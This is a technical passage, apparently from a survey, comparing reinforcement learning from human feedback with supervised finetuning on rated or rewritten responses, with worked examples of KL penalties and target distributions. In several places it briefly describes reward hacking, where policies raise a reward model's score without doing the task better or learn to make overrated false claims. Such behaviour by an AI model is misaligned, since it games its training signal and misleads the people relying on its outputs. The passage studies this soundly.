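For the sentiment task, the KL target was 10 nats. Suppose β is 0.05 and the policy has drifted to 13 nats. The relative error is (13 − 10)/10 = 0.3, which the clip function reduces to 0.2. The new β is 0.05 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.051. This penalizes drift slightly more, which pushes the KL back towards 10. If the KL were 9 nats, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall to 0.0495.

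Clipping limits changes in β to at most 2% per update, so a single unusual KL measurement has little effect. A persistent excess still has a large effect, since 35 maximum increases in a row would double β. The developer sets a target for the KL divergence, and the controller adjusts β to reach it. A target of 10 nats for a 24-token continuation is about 0.4 nats per token.

### Results on style

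Ziegler and colleagues tested the method by having the policy continue short passages from a collection of books in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. Training used 5,000 human comparisons for each style. Labelers preferred the trained policy's continuation to the original model's 88% of the time for the positive style and 86% for the descriptive one. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model continued with lines such as "Hello, can I help you?", while in one of the trained policy's continuations the constable smiled and waved them in, "his eyes twinkling".

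Policies trained on 20,000 comparisons did about as well as those trained on 5,000. The source of the reward mattered more. When one policy was trained on people's choices of the happiest continuation and another's reward came from a classifier of positive and negative product reviews, labelers preferred the first 77% of the time.

The 88% and 86% figures show that a small amount of feedback can change a model's style through reinforcement learning, but not that this works better than supervised finetuning, because the comparison was with the original model, which had no training in either style. The judges also came from the same pool of labelers who supplied the training data, so a high win rate could partly reflect their habits. The summarisation results make this a concern, since the policies learned mostly to copy sentences from the source and labelers approved.

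### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with larger models and closer supervision of the labelers. Their data came from Reddit, where users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). After filtering, they had about 123,000 posts with summaries. They finetuned models on these summaries as supervised baselines and collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. They then trained policies with PPO and a KL penalty, starting from the supervised models. On a subset of the comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

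Labelers compared each model's summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written. They preferred the summaries of the 1.3B policy trained on human feedback 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times larger 43% of the time. They preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries about 65% of the time, even after the researchers controlled for length.

That correction matters because the policies had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the 6.7B policy and its supervised counterpart, and the remaining difference is large. Labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality and gave the 6.7B policy a perfect score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the Reddit users' own summaries.

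The policies also did well on news articles, which they had never trained on. The 6.7B policy came close to a model of the same size finetuned on news summaries, although its summaries were much shorter. The supervised models trained on Reddit posts did clearly worse. These results make it less likely that the policy only learned what labelers like in Reddit summaries.

### Whether more demonstrations would do as well

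One objection is that the supervised models had poor training data. They imitated text written by Reddit users, while the reinforcement learning policies benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. With more demonstrations, supervised finetuning might have caught up.

Stiennon and colleagues give reasons to doubt that more demonstrations of the same kind would be enough. The supervised loss does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. Suppose the next word in a human summary is "sister" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.69 whether the remaining probability is on "sibling", which would be harmless, or on "mother", which would make the summary false. A larger dataset would improve the model's estimates, but the loss would still not penalize a false statement more than a synonym.

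A model that imitated the Reddit users perfectly would reproduce their weak summaries as well as their good ones, so it should win about half of its comparisons with them. More demonstrations could bring a model closer to that level, but the 1.3B policy had already passed it. An imitator can do somewhat better by always choosing its most likely next token, which tends to remove eccentric wording. The researchers generated their evaluation summaries this way, and the large supervised model still won only 43% of the time.

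More human-written text does not directly address mistakes that arise from a model's own earlier tokens, because people rarely demonstrate how to recover from an error that only a model would make. Ziegler and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in dialogue, where a long exchange gives the model more chances to end up with text unlike its training data.

These arguments are weaker when the demonstrations are better. If the trained labelers had written the summaries themselves, the supervised model would have had better examples to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have required spending a similar amount of labeler time on high-quality demonstrations, which they did not do because of the cost. Their results therefore show that reinforcement learning on careful judgements beats imitation of ordinary text, but not that it beats imitation of equally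 careful demonstrations. The arguments also apply less well to supervised finetuning on responses that a model wrote and people selected, since those examples contain the model's own phrasing and leave out its worst attempts.

### Reinforcement learning in current post-training

Recent developers have kept both methods but changed the source of the reward. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the three stages in which the Allen Institute for AI finetuned its OLMo 2 models. The first was supervised finetuning. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The third was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed program, such as one that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, replaces the learned reward model.

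In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the same sequence to train Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found gains at each stage. They report that training on pairs improved the model beyond what supervised finetuning alone could achieve and prepared it for reinforcement learning. They then continued their best reinforcement learning run for another three weeks, which produced a stronger model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Some prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, such as those for general chat, had no checkable answer.

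Supervised finetuning datasets have also grown. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 procedure and used 2.1 million examples for supervised finetuning, compared with InstructGPT's 13,000. It used 150,000 pairs for DPO.

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without supervised finetuning first. The reward came from rules that checked the accuracy and format of each answer. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers avoided a neural reward model because they had found that such models may suffer from reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. The Olmo 3 release also includes RL-Zero models, which were trained directly from the base model.

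*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different combination of these methods. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each through finetuning and then reinforcement learning with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a value function. Rules and test cases supplied the reward for tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with the policy itself, which evaluated responses against a written rubric. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train the policy to judge responses, and reports that this approach needed only a small set of human annotations. A possible weakness is that a model that misjudges what makes a response good could both produce bad responses and reward them.

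| Model | Training before reinforcement learning | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Supervised finetuning | Reward model trained on human comparisons |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Pretraining only | Rules for accuracy and format |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Supervised finetuning, then DPO | Checkable answers, with some open-ended tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4 specialists (2026) | Finetuning | Rules and tests, or the model's own judgements against a rubric |

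DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model through on-policy distillation, which replaced a stage of reinforcement learning in its previous recipe. The final model generates responses, and training lowers KL(model, specialist) on them. RLHF's penalty uses the same direction of KL divergence, but here the model is trained to stay close to a better model, and there is no reward. The method is a form of imitation, but it keeps one of the main attractions of reinforcement learning because it still corrects the model on text the model wrote itself.

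Both developers publish their recipes in unusual detail, so the recipes may not be typical of those used in closed laboratories. Still, they fit Lambert's more general account of modern post-training.

These recipes support some parts of the original case more than others. Training on the model's own responses has become standard, and a program that checks answers removes the limit set by human judges, at least in mathematics and code. But success with checkable answers is weak evidence that a reward model trained on human preferences is worth maximising, and DeepSeek has moved away from such models. A program that checks a final answer also doesn't become less accurate as the policy's style drifts, so one of Ziegler's reasons for the KL penalty is weaker here, and some recent recipes omit the penalty.

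## The case for supervised finetuning on human feedback

A developer who does not trust a learned reward model enough to maximise it can still use the human judgements it was trained on. The developer can use those judgements to choose texts for the language model to imitate, then train it on them with ordinary supervised finetuning (SFT). On this view, a reinforcement learning stage is unnecessary.

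The case for supervised finetuning (SFT) is mostly practical. The examples form a fixed dataset, which a developer can read before training to see what the model will learn. Engineers already know how the loss behaves, because pretraining uses the same one. SFT also moves the model only towards responses in the dataset, whereas PPO's many small updates move it towards higher reward model scores, including scores that are too high by mistake.

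There is also an argument from information theory for supervised finetuning. Swamy and colleagues (2026) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can lose information from the human data but cannot add any, and neither can responses sampled from the policy. Training the language model directly on the human data should therefore work at least as well as reinforcement learning. They also offer an explanation of why it often doesn't. When judging a response is easier than writing one, a good reward model takes less data to learn than a good policy does. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward model. The information argument would be decisive with unlimited data, but human feedback is scarce.

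### Small curated datasets

In OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tested how much finetuning on a very small dataset could change a model's behaviour. They chose eight sensitive topics, such as health, injustice and terrorism, and described the behaviour they wanted on each. On health, for example, the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. They prepared 80 texts in question-and-answer form, each 40 to 340 words long, and finetuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on them. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, compared with 570 gigabytes for GPT-3's training data.

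They also finetuned control models on a dataset similar in size and writing style to the 80 texts. Three people rated each response from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. The models trained on the 80 texts scored highest, and the method worked better on larger models. The controls make it unlikely that the improvement came only from a more polished style.

The test had only five prompts per topic, and the researchers revised the dataset in response to their evaluations, which may have fitted the examples to the test. They leave open how well the method works on real users' prompts and who should choose the values. A small dataset at least makes that choice visible, because anyone can read 80 texts in an afternoon and object to one of them, which nobody can do with the parameters of a reward model.

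### Filtering, weighting and conditioning

A larger dataset contains responses of mixed quality, so the developer needs a rule for using their ratings. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, compared three rules on about 100,000 responses scored by a reward model. For a prompt x and a response y with score r, the losses are

filtering: loss = − log π(y | x) if r > t, and 0 otherwise

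weighting: loss = − exp(r / β) × log π(y | x)

conditioning: loss = − log π(y | x, label for r)

Filtering drops every response that scores at or below a threshold t. For FeedME, OpenAI set the threshold so that only model samples with the top rating passed.

Weighting, or reward-weighted regression, keeps every response but gives better ones more influence. Here β divides the reward, so a smaller β favours high-scoring responses more strongly.

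Conditioning, or conditional training, attaches the feedback to the input as a label. After training, the developer supplies the label for a good response. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, placed one of two labels, for good or bad text, before every sentence or line of code. Hu and colleagues wrote the numerical score into the prompt instead.

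Suppose a dataset contains four responses to "Why is the sky blue?", which labelers rated 7, 5, 3 and 1. Following Hu and colleagues, we subtract the mean (4) from each rating and divide by the standard deviation (2.24). We also use their settings, t = 0 and β = 5, and add β = 1 for comparison.

| Response | Rating | Normalised score | Filtering weight | Weight at β = 5 | Weight at β = 1 | Label |
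|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 7 | 1.34 | 1 | 1.31 | 3.83 | Good |
| Correct but terse | 5 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.56 | Good |
| Vague | 3 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.64 | Bad |
| Fluent but false | 1 | −1.34 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.26 | Bad |

If a model then fitted these four examples perfectly, it would give the responses the following probabilities:

| Training | Clear | Terse | Vague | False |
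|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT on all four | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Filtering | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighting, β = 5 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Weighting, β = 1 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Conditioning, with the good label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditioning, with the bad label | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At β = 5, weighting the responses has almost the same effect as plain SFT on all four, and the false answer keeps a probability of 0.19. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, most normalised scores were between −2.5 and 2.5, so most weights were between about 0.6 and 1.65. Their dataset included responses that people had rejected in comparisons, and the weighted model learned to imitate those almost as strongly as the rest. This probably helps explain why people ranked it the least helpful of the three models, below even one trained only with SFT on instructions.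 A smaller β would suppress the bad responses, but a few top-scoring responses would then dominate. At β = 0.25, the clear answer would get 36 times the weight of the terse one, which is also correct.

Filtering and conditioning give the same result on this batch if the developer uses the good label, so conditioning can do better only through what a network learns across many prompts. A vague answer still contains grammar and facts, and seeing it under the bad label may help the model learn what separates good answers from bad. The conditional model did best of the three in the human ranking.

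In one example, Hu and colleagues asked the model how to improve time management and set the score label to different values. At 5, the model listed practical steps. At 0, its response was a question, and at −5 it produced an unrelated request for Python code. Very few training responses had scored near 5, so setting the label to 5 relies on the model to extrapolate.

### Best-of-n, then finetuning

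Filtering works only if the dataset contains good responses. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, get them by having the model produce several candidates. Each round has three steps:

1. The model generates K responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt goes into a new dataset.
3. The developer finetunes the model on that dataset, and the improved model starts the next round.

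Choosing the best of n samples in this way is called best-of-n sampling, and repeatedly training the model to imitate the chosen samples is a form of expert iteration. STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, which other teams published in 2022 and 2023, also finetune a model on its own successful responses.

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on Meta's LLaMA-7B, using conversations in which people had marked the better of two replies. The average score was 0.77 after ordinary SFT. RAFT raised it to 2.18 with K = 8 samples, 2.25 with K = 16 and 2.33 with K = 32, so quadrupling the number of samples added only 0.15. The gain from a larger K grows at most in proportion to √(log K), which Dong and colleagues give as a reason for running several rounds instead of one round with a huge K.

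A short calculation shows another reason for going back to the model for new samples. Let q be the model that generated the responses and π the model in training. The average reward of π equals

average over q's responses of [ r × π(y) / q(y) ]

For any positive number z, z is at least 1 + ln z. If rewards are never negative, the average reward of π is therefore at least

average over q's responses of [ r × (1 + ln(π(y) / q(y))) ]

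Training can change only the ln π(y) term in this second expression, so maximising the expression amounts to SFT with each response weighted by its reward. If the reward is 1 for responses that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, this is filtered SFT. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) use this connection to explain that SFT on curated data often works so well because it maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

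The bound is exact when π equals q and loosens as they diverge. If a response is twice as likely under π as under q, the bound weights its reward by 1.69 instead of 2. If it is five times as likely, the weight is 2.61 instead of 5. Sampling new responses from the current model makes π and q equal again. To correct for the difference without new samples, Qin and Springenberg propose multiplying each response's loss by an importance weight. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes this weight as the response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and clips it so that no response counts for too much or too little.

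This makes supervised finetuning harder to distinguish from reinforcement learning. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that methods like RAFT are a special case of REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, with a reward of 1 or 0. Someone who accepts repeated best-of-n accepts training on the model's own samples and selecting them with a reward model, but can still reject the penalty on bad responses and PPO's additional components.

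Repeated best-of-n also weakens the claim that SFT doesn't exploit the reward model. The highest-scoring of 32 responses may have scored highest because the reward model overrated it, and the next round starts from a model trained to imitate such responses. Dong and colleagues answer that a developer can check the selected responses for signs of reward hacking before training on them, because they are ordinary text. That is an advantage, but each round selected 2,048 responses and a run took ten or more rounds, so a developer would read only a sample. The basic method also doesn't measure how far the model drifts. *Agent Q* (2024) observes that such methods limit divergence only implicitly, through the number of training rounds, though Dong and colleagues show how to subtract a KL penalty from the scores before selecting responses.

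### Rewriting responses after written criticism

Ratings can only be used to choose among existing responses. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used written criticism to create better ones. They had an InstructGPT model summarise 100 Reddit posts and wrote comments on what was wrong with the summaries. The same model then produced 20 rewrites of each summary based on the comment. The researchers used an automatic similarity measure to select the rewrite closest in meaning to each comment, then finetuned the 175B GPT-3 on the 100 selected rewrites.

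Evaluators compared summaries of 100 new posts with the ones Reddit users had written:

| Model | Win rate against Reddit users' summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.0 ± 3.9% |
| InstructGPT | 35.0 ± 4.8% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on the original 100 summaries | 44.0 ± 5.0% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on the 100 rewrites | 51.0 ± 5.0% |

So 100 examples were enough to match the Reddit users. Most of the improvement came from imitating InstructGPT's uncorrected summaries, which raised GPT-3's win rate by 25 points. Training on the summaries rewritten in response to criticism added another 7. In a direct comparison, evaluators preferred the model trained on rewrites 57.0 ± 5.0% of the time, which is suggestive but not conclusive on a test of this size.

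*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) repeated the experiment with up to 5,000 posts and paid annotators. The annotators also wrote their own summaries, which evaluators preferred to the Reddit users' 72% of the time. Compared against the annotators' summaries, a model finetuned on 5,000 rewrites won 31.3 ± 1.7% of the time, and one finetuned on the annotators' summaries won 28.9 ± 1.7%. Finetuning on only 100 examples had succeeded in the earlier experiment, but this time the resulting model did worse than the FeedME model that wrote the first drafts. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the difference came from the feedback. In 2022 they had written the comments themselves and often specified what the rewrite should include, while the annotators' comments were more varied.

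Rewrites made better training examples than the annotators' summaries, even though the annotators' summaries were better. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to approximate the rewrites more closely, and they measured a lower loss on the rewrites.

The method needs a capable model. In a simpler test, which was to remove specified offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else, the 175B GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the 6.7B version 8.7%. Later work extended the method to other tasks, and *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer et al., 2024) reports that the method uses data more efficiently than training on demonstrations alone.

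Advocates of supervised finetuning on human feedback believe it is safer as well as more informative. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, a post that introduces the method to alignment researchers, argues that a comparison leaves the reason for the choice ambiguous. In the post's example, a learner can't tell whether a person liked its behaviour because it reached the goal or because it ran to the right. A written comment can give the reason, and the rewrite then shows the model what to change, whereas RLHF rewards anything that raises the score. The post concedes that comparisons are much easier to collect and that each response to be rewritten needs a new comment.

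### The reinforcement learning runs that Korbak and colleagues left out

Korbak and colleagues mainly studied the use of feedback during pretraining, but they also finetuned ordinary pretrained models with filtering, weighting, conditional training and two related losses. They mention only in a footnote that they also tried reinforcement learning with KL penalties, and excluded it because they "did not obtain results competitive with supervised finetuning".

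Korbak had already published on reinforcement learning with KL penalties, so the team knew the method well. But the footnote gives no numbers and doesn't specify the algorithm, the value of β or how many settings the researchers tried. This matters because they searched for the best learning rate and batch size for every supervised loss on every task, but may have put less effort into tuning reinforcement learning.

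The setting also favoured SFT. The models had 124 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the largest GPT-3, so they produced few good samples for reinforcement learning to use. The rewards came from a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a program that checks the style of Python code. These tools can label any amount of existing text, and the supervised runs used at least hundreds of millions of tokens of it. A reward model can extend a small set of human judgements to new text, but this gave reinforcement learning little advantage here because feedback was already plentiful.

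The remark is therefore reasonable evidence that SFT was easier to get working on small models with automatic rewards, but it provides very little evidence about large models with rewards learned from human preferences.

### What filtering throws away

The most common objection to filtering is that it discards what a model could learn from bad responses. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested this by training two small Qwen models on mathematics, penalising wrong answers without reinforcing right ones. The trained models outperformed their base models whether they had one attempt at a problem or 256, and often matched or beat models trained with PPO and GRPO. Penalising a wrong answer shifts some of its probability to other answers that were already plausible under the model.

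A developer cannot get this benefit safely by reversing the sign of the SFT loss for bad responses. Each halving of a bad response's probability would lower the loss by 0.69, however small the probability already was, so training could keep pushing it down indefinitely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that this eventually makes the model degenerate. Dropping the bad responses bounds the objective and keeps training stable, but the model stays closer to its data and needs new samples sooner, and the computation used on rejected responses is wasted. The paper's algorithm instead keeps the bad responses and shrinks the penalty as their probability falls.

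Supervised methods can also keep bad responses without penalising them, by changing what those responses are examples of. Conditional training does this with labels. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the instruction to fit the response. A mediocre answer could correctly answer a request for one that ranks about 75% in the training data. In the paper's experiments, the rewritten instruction depended on whether the model's answer was right.

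*NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's answers as a mixture of a distribution of right answers and a distribution of wrong ones. Fitting the wrong-answer distribution to the model's mistakes also changes the right-answer distribution, because the two must add up to the original mixture. On mathematics, this supervised method clearly outperformed filtering and matched or beat GRPO.

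Supervised finetuning can improve a model even when the responses it imitates end in wrong answers. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) finetuned a 14B Qwen model on 19,000 such responses, and it scored about 32% higher on a mathematics competition than the standard instruction-tuned version. Training on the same number of correct responses did 5 to 10% better still. The responses came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so the smaller model was probably learning habits such as checking its work, which R1 shows even when it gets the answer wrong.

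It is less clear how much filtering loses in practice. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on successful responses, was competitive with PPO and GRPO. It traced most of GRPO's advantage to skipping prompts on which every response was wrong. This is compatible with the good results from penalizing wrong answers alone. If every answer is either right or wrong, making right answers more likely has much the same effect as making wrong ones less likely, and either may be enough. With human preferences, a filter discards more useful information because most responses are partly good.

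### When the dataset goes stale

A fixed dataset records judgements of responses written by an earlier model or a person. As training changes the model, it starts making mistakes that nobody has rated. Dong and colleagues draw on the theory of learning from fixed data to argue that a model can compete with the best possible policy only if the dataset covers the situations that policy would reach, which is unrealistic given the number of possible responses. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own methods.

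The usual remedy is to collect new responses from the improved model. *CUA-Master* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. After each round, the developers add newly verified sequences of actions to the dataset and finetune again from the same base checkpoint. Restarting prevents errors from one round from carrying over through the model's parameters, although they can still carry over through the data.

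Fresh sampling gives up the fixed dataset, which was one of the original attractions, and requires new judgements. These are easy to get where a program can verify the result, as in *CUA-Master*. Where people have to judge, the developer must pay for more labels each round or rely on a reward model. The *CUA-Master* developers still added reinforcement learning at the end to get past a plateau. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes the same order, SFT and then reinforcement learning, as common among builders of research agents.

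### Errors in the ratings

A model trained by supervised finetuning on human feedback imitates whatever the raters approved, including outputs they approved by mistake. In the 2023 summarisation study by Scheurer and colleagues, annotators agreed with one another on 70% of selected comparisons and with the researchers on 81%.

The harm depends on what proportion of the candidate responses are good. Suppose raters give top marks to 60% of good responses and 10% of bad ones. If half of the candidates are good, a filter that keeps only top marks produces a dataset in which 14% of the examples are bad. If only a fifth are good, as on a hard task, 40% of the examples are bad, even though the raters' error rates are the same.

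Rater errors also affect reinforcement learning, because the reward model learns from the same raters. A reward model can average out careless mistakes that go in both directions, while a filter keeps each wrongly approved response as a training example. But consistent errors are worse for reinforcement learning. If raters approve of confident false claims 10% of the time, a model finetuned on the approved responses will make such claims about as often as they appear in that data. If the reward model overrates these claims, a policy trained against it can learn to make them in nearly every response.

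Developers of a supervised dataset can also have a second person reread the approved examples and remove the bad ones. This works for careless ratings, but it doesn't help when the second reader finds a false claim as convincing as the first reader did.

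## The view that both methods approximate the same target distribution

Reinforcement learning and supervised finetuning (SFT) may be different ways to train much the same model. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show that the reference model reweighted by reward is the only distribution over responses that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. They argue that finetuning means approximating such a distribution, and that reinforcement learning is only one way to do it.

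### Why maximising reward alone leads to collapse

Suppose that for some prompt the reference model can give only three responses:

| Response | Probability under the reference model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 |

C has the highest reward, 2, so moving any probability from A or B to C raises a policy's average reward. Without a penalty, the best policy therefore always gives C. If several responses tied for the highest reward, the best policies could divide the probability among them in any way, but every other response would have zero probability.

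Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that the optimum would be the same even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. It would also be the same if training tried every possible response, so better labels and better exploration cannot remove the problem.

How much collapse matters depends on the task. Giving the same story to every user who asks for one is a fault, but someone who asks for a translation may need only the best translation. Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for wanting only the best answer, but argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that sampling several answers and combining them often works better than taking the most likely one.

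The result describes the optimum, but a real training run can stop well before reaching it. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much variety models lose in practice.

### Deriving the target distribution

For one prompt, the penalised objective is

objective = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all responses y. The reward r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), so we can move it inside the logarithm:

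objective = − β × Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ] )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in square brackets don't add up to one. Call their sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the target:

target(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the square brackets with Z × target(y) then gives

objective = β × log Z − β × KL(policy, target)

Z depends only on the reference model, the reward and β, so training cannot change it. Raising the objective therefore always lowers KL(policy, target), and the objective is highest when the policy equals the target. The penalty in the original objective is a different quantity, KL(policy, reference).

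In the example with β = 1, the three terms are 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68 and 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.37. They add up to Z = 1.75, so the target is about (0.40, 0.39, 0.21). We can check the identity on the untrained reference model. Its average reward is 0.35 and its penalty is zero, so its objective is 0.35, which equals log Z − KL(reference, target) = 0.56 − 0.21.

### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and normalizes the result. The target distribution has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

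Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not the target, so we can subtract 2 from each reward in the example. At β = 1, the exponentials become 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If a judge approved A, B and C with those probabilities as the reference model produced a long stream of responses, about 40% of the approved responses would be A, 39% B and 21% C, which is the target. A is still the most common because the reference model produces it so often. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. The target is then the model's distribution of text, given that the text is inoffensive.

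On this reading, β sets how much the evidence counts. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, the target is about (0.004, 0.084, 0.912). As β approaches zero, the target concentrates on C, and as β grows, it approaches the reference model.

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of this view as separating the choice of a target distribution from the method used to approximate it. A model can be bad because its target fails to capture what people want or because it approximates a good target poorly, and these faults need different remedies. The target doesn't have to come from a reward model. If a chatbot must never swear, its target can give zero probability to any response with a swear word and keep the reference model's relative probabilities for all other responses.

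Approximation is necessary because nobody can compute Z for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible responses of just 20 tokens. We can easily compute how much more likely one response is than another under the target, since Z cancels, but that doesn't tell us how to generate responses from the target.

PPO approximates the target distribution by training a policy, which statisticians would call variational inference. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and select among its samples. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built on models whose parameters are not public. Several copies of the agent work in parallel, a small trained network predicts the reward each will earn, and the algorithm repeatedly drops unpromising attempts and duplicates promising ones. With enough copies, the surviving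 attempts approximate the target distribution. On shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting, and with more computation it also beat GRPO. GRPO needs access to a model's parameters, so the method's advantage over it may partly reflect a stronger underlying model.

The Bayesian reading also suggests that a finetuned model is still a text predictor, but one that predicts only the kind of text people approve of. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat both SFT and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as ways of conditioning a pretrained model, but they are unsure whether this is the best framework for RLHF. The formula for the target distribution cannot settle the question, because it specifies which responses a model gives and not how the model computes them.

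### Supervised finetuning and the other direction of KL

SFT lowers KL(data, model), so its target is the distribution the training examples come from. Suppose a developer samples from the reference model and keeps only responses with a reward of at least 1. This removes A and leaves B and C in their original ratio of five to one, so the target is (0, 0.83, 0.17).

Now suppose the developer samples four responses at a time and keeps the best. A survives only if all four are A, which has probability 0.70⁴ = 0.24. C survives unless all four samples miss it, which has probability 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19. The remaining 0.57 goes to B. The table compares these targets with the others at β = 1:

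| Distribution | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference model | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| RLHF target, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| RLHF target, β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 2.54 | −0.63 |
| SFT on rewards of at least 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.20 | −0.04 |
| SFT on best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
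| Reward alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

Best-of-4 comes close to the optimum for β = 1 without calculating a penalty. The filter does worse than the untrained model because it removes A altogether, which moves the distribution far from the reference. So these two common forms of SFT on feedback have targets that resemble the RLHF target but differ from it.

A developer can also make the two methods' targets equal by sampling responses from the reference model and multiplying each response's loss by exp(r/β), the weighting rule from the previous section. The weighted data then follow the RLHF target exactly. SFT on these data lowers KL(target, model), while reinforcement learning lowers KL(model, target).

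The direction of the KL divergence matters because real models cannot match the target exactly. Suppose a model splits its probability between A and B and never gives C. At β = 1, its KL(model, target) is only 0.24 nats, but its KL(target, model) is infinite. During RL, this model would never sample C, so it would never receive the reward for C. About a fifth of the weighted SFT data would be C, but SFT has this advantage only if someone has already found C, which takes about 20 samples from the reference model on average. Neither method would be likely to find a response with a probability of one in a billion.

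*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single tokens. At each position, the target in ordinary SFT gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1 and every other token, even a synonym, a probability of 0. Many newer variants in effect move some of that probability to other tokens. The researchers' own version moves more of it when the model gives the demonstrated token a low probability, and distributes it according to the current model's probabilities, reweighted by those of a teacher model. They derive this reweighting from a reward with a KL penalty, so the supervised loss contains the RLHF formula. Their version outperformed the alternatives in all ten combinations of reasoning dataset and model tested.

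### Distributional control

If the target distribution is what matters, it should be possible to train a model towards it without maximising a reward. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) had already done so in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They specify what the model's output should be like on average, find the distribution that meets this condition while staying as close as possible to the original model, and then train a policy to match it.

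Only 7.4% of the short biographies one of their models wrote were about women, and the researchers set a target of 50%. The distribution closest to the original model's that meets this target multiplies the weight of every biography of a woman by about 12.5 and then rescales. A reward of 2.53 for each such biography, with β = 1, would give the same target distribution, but the developer would need to know the original 7.4% to calculate that reward. After training, about 36% of the biographies were about women.

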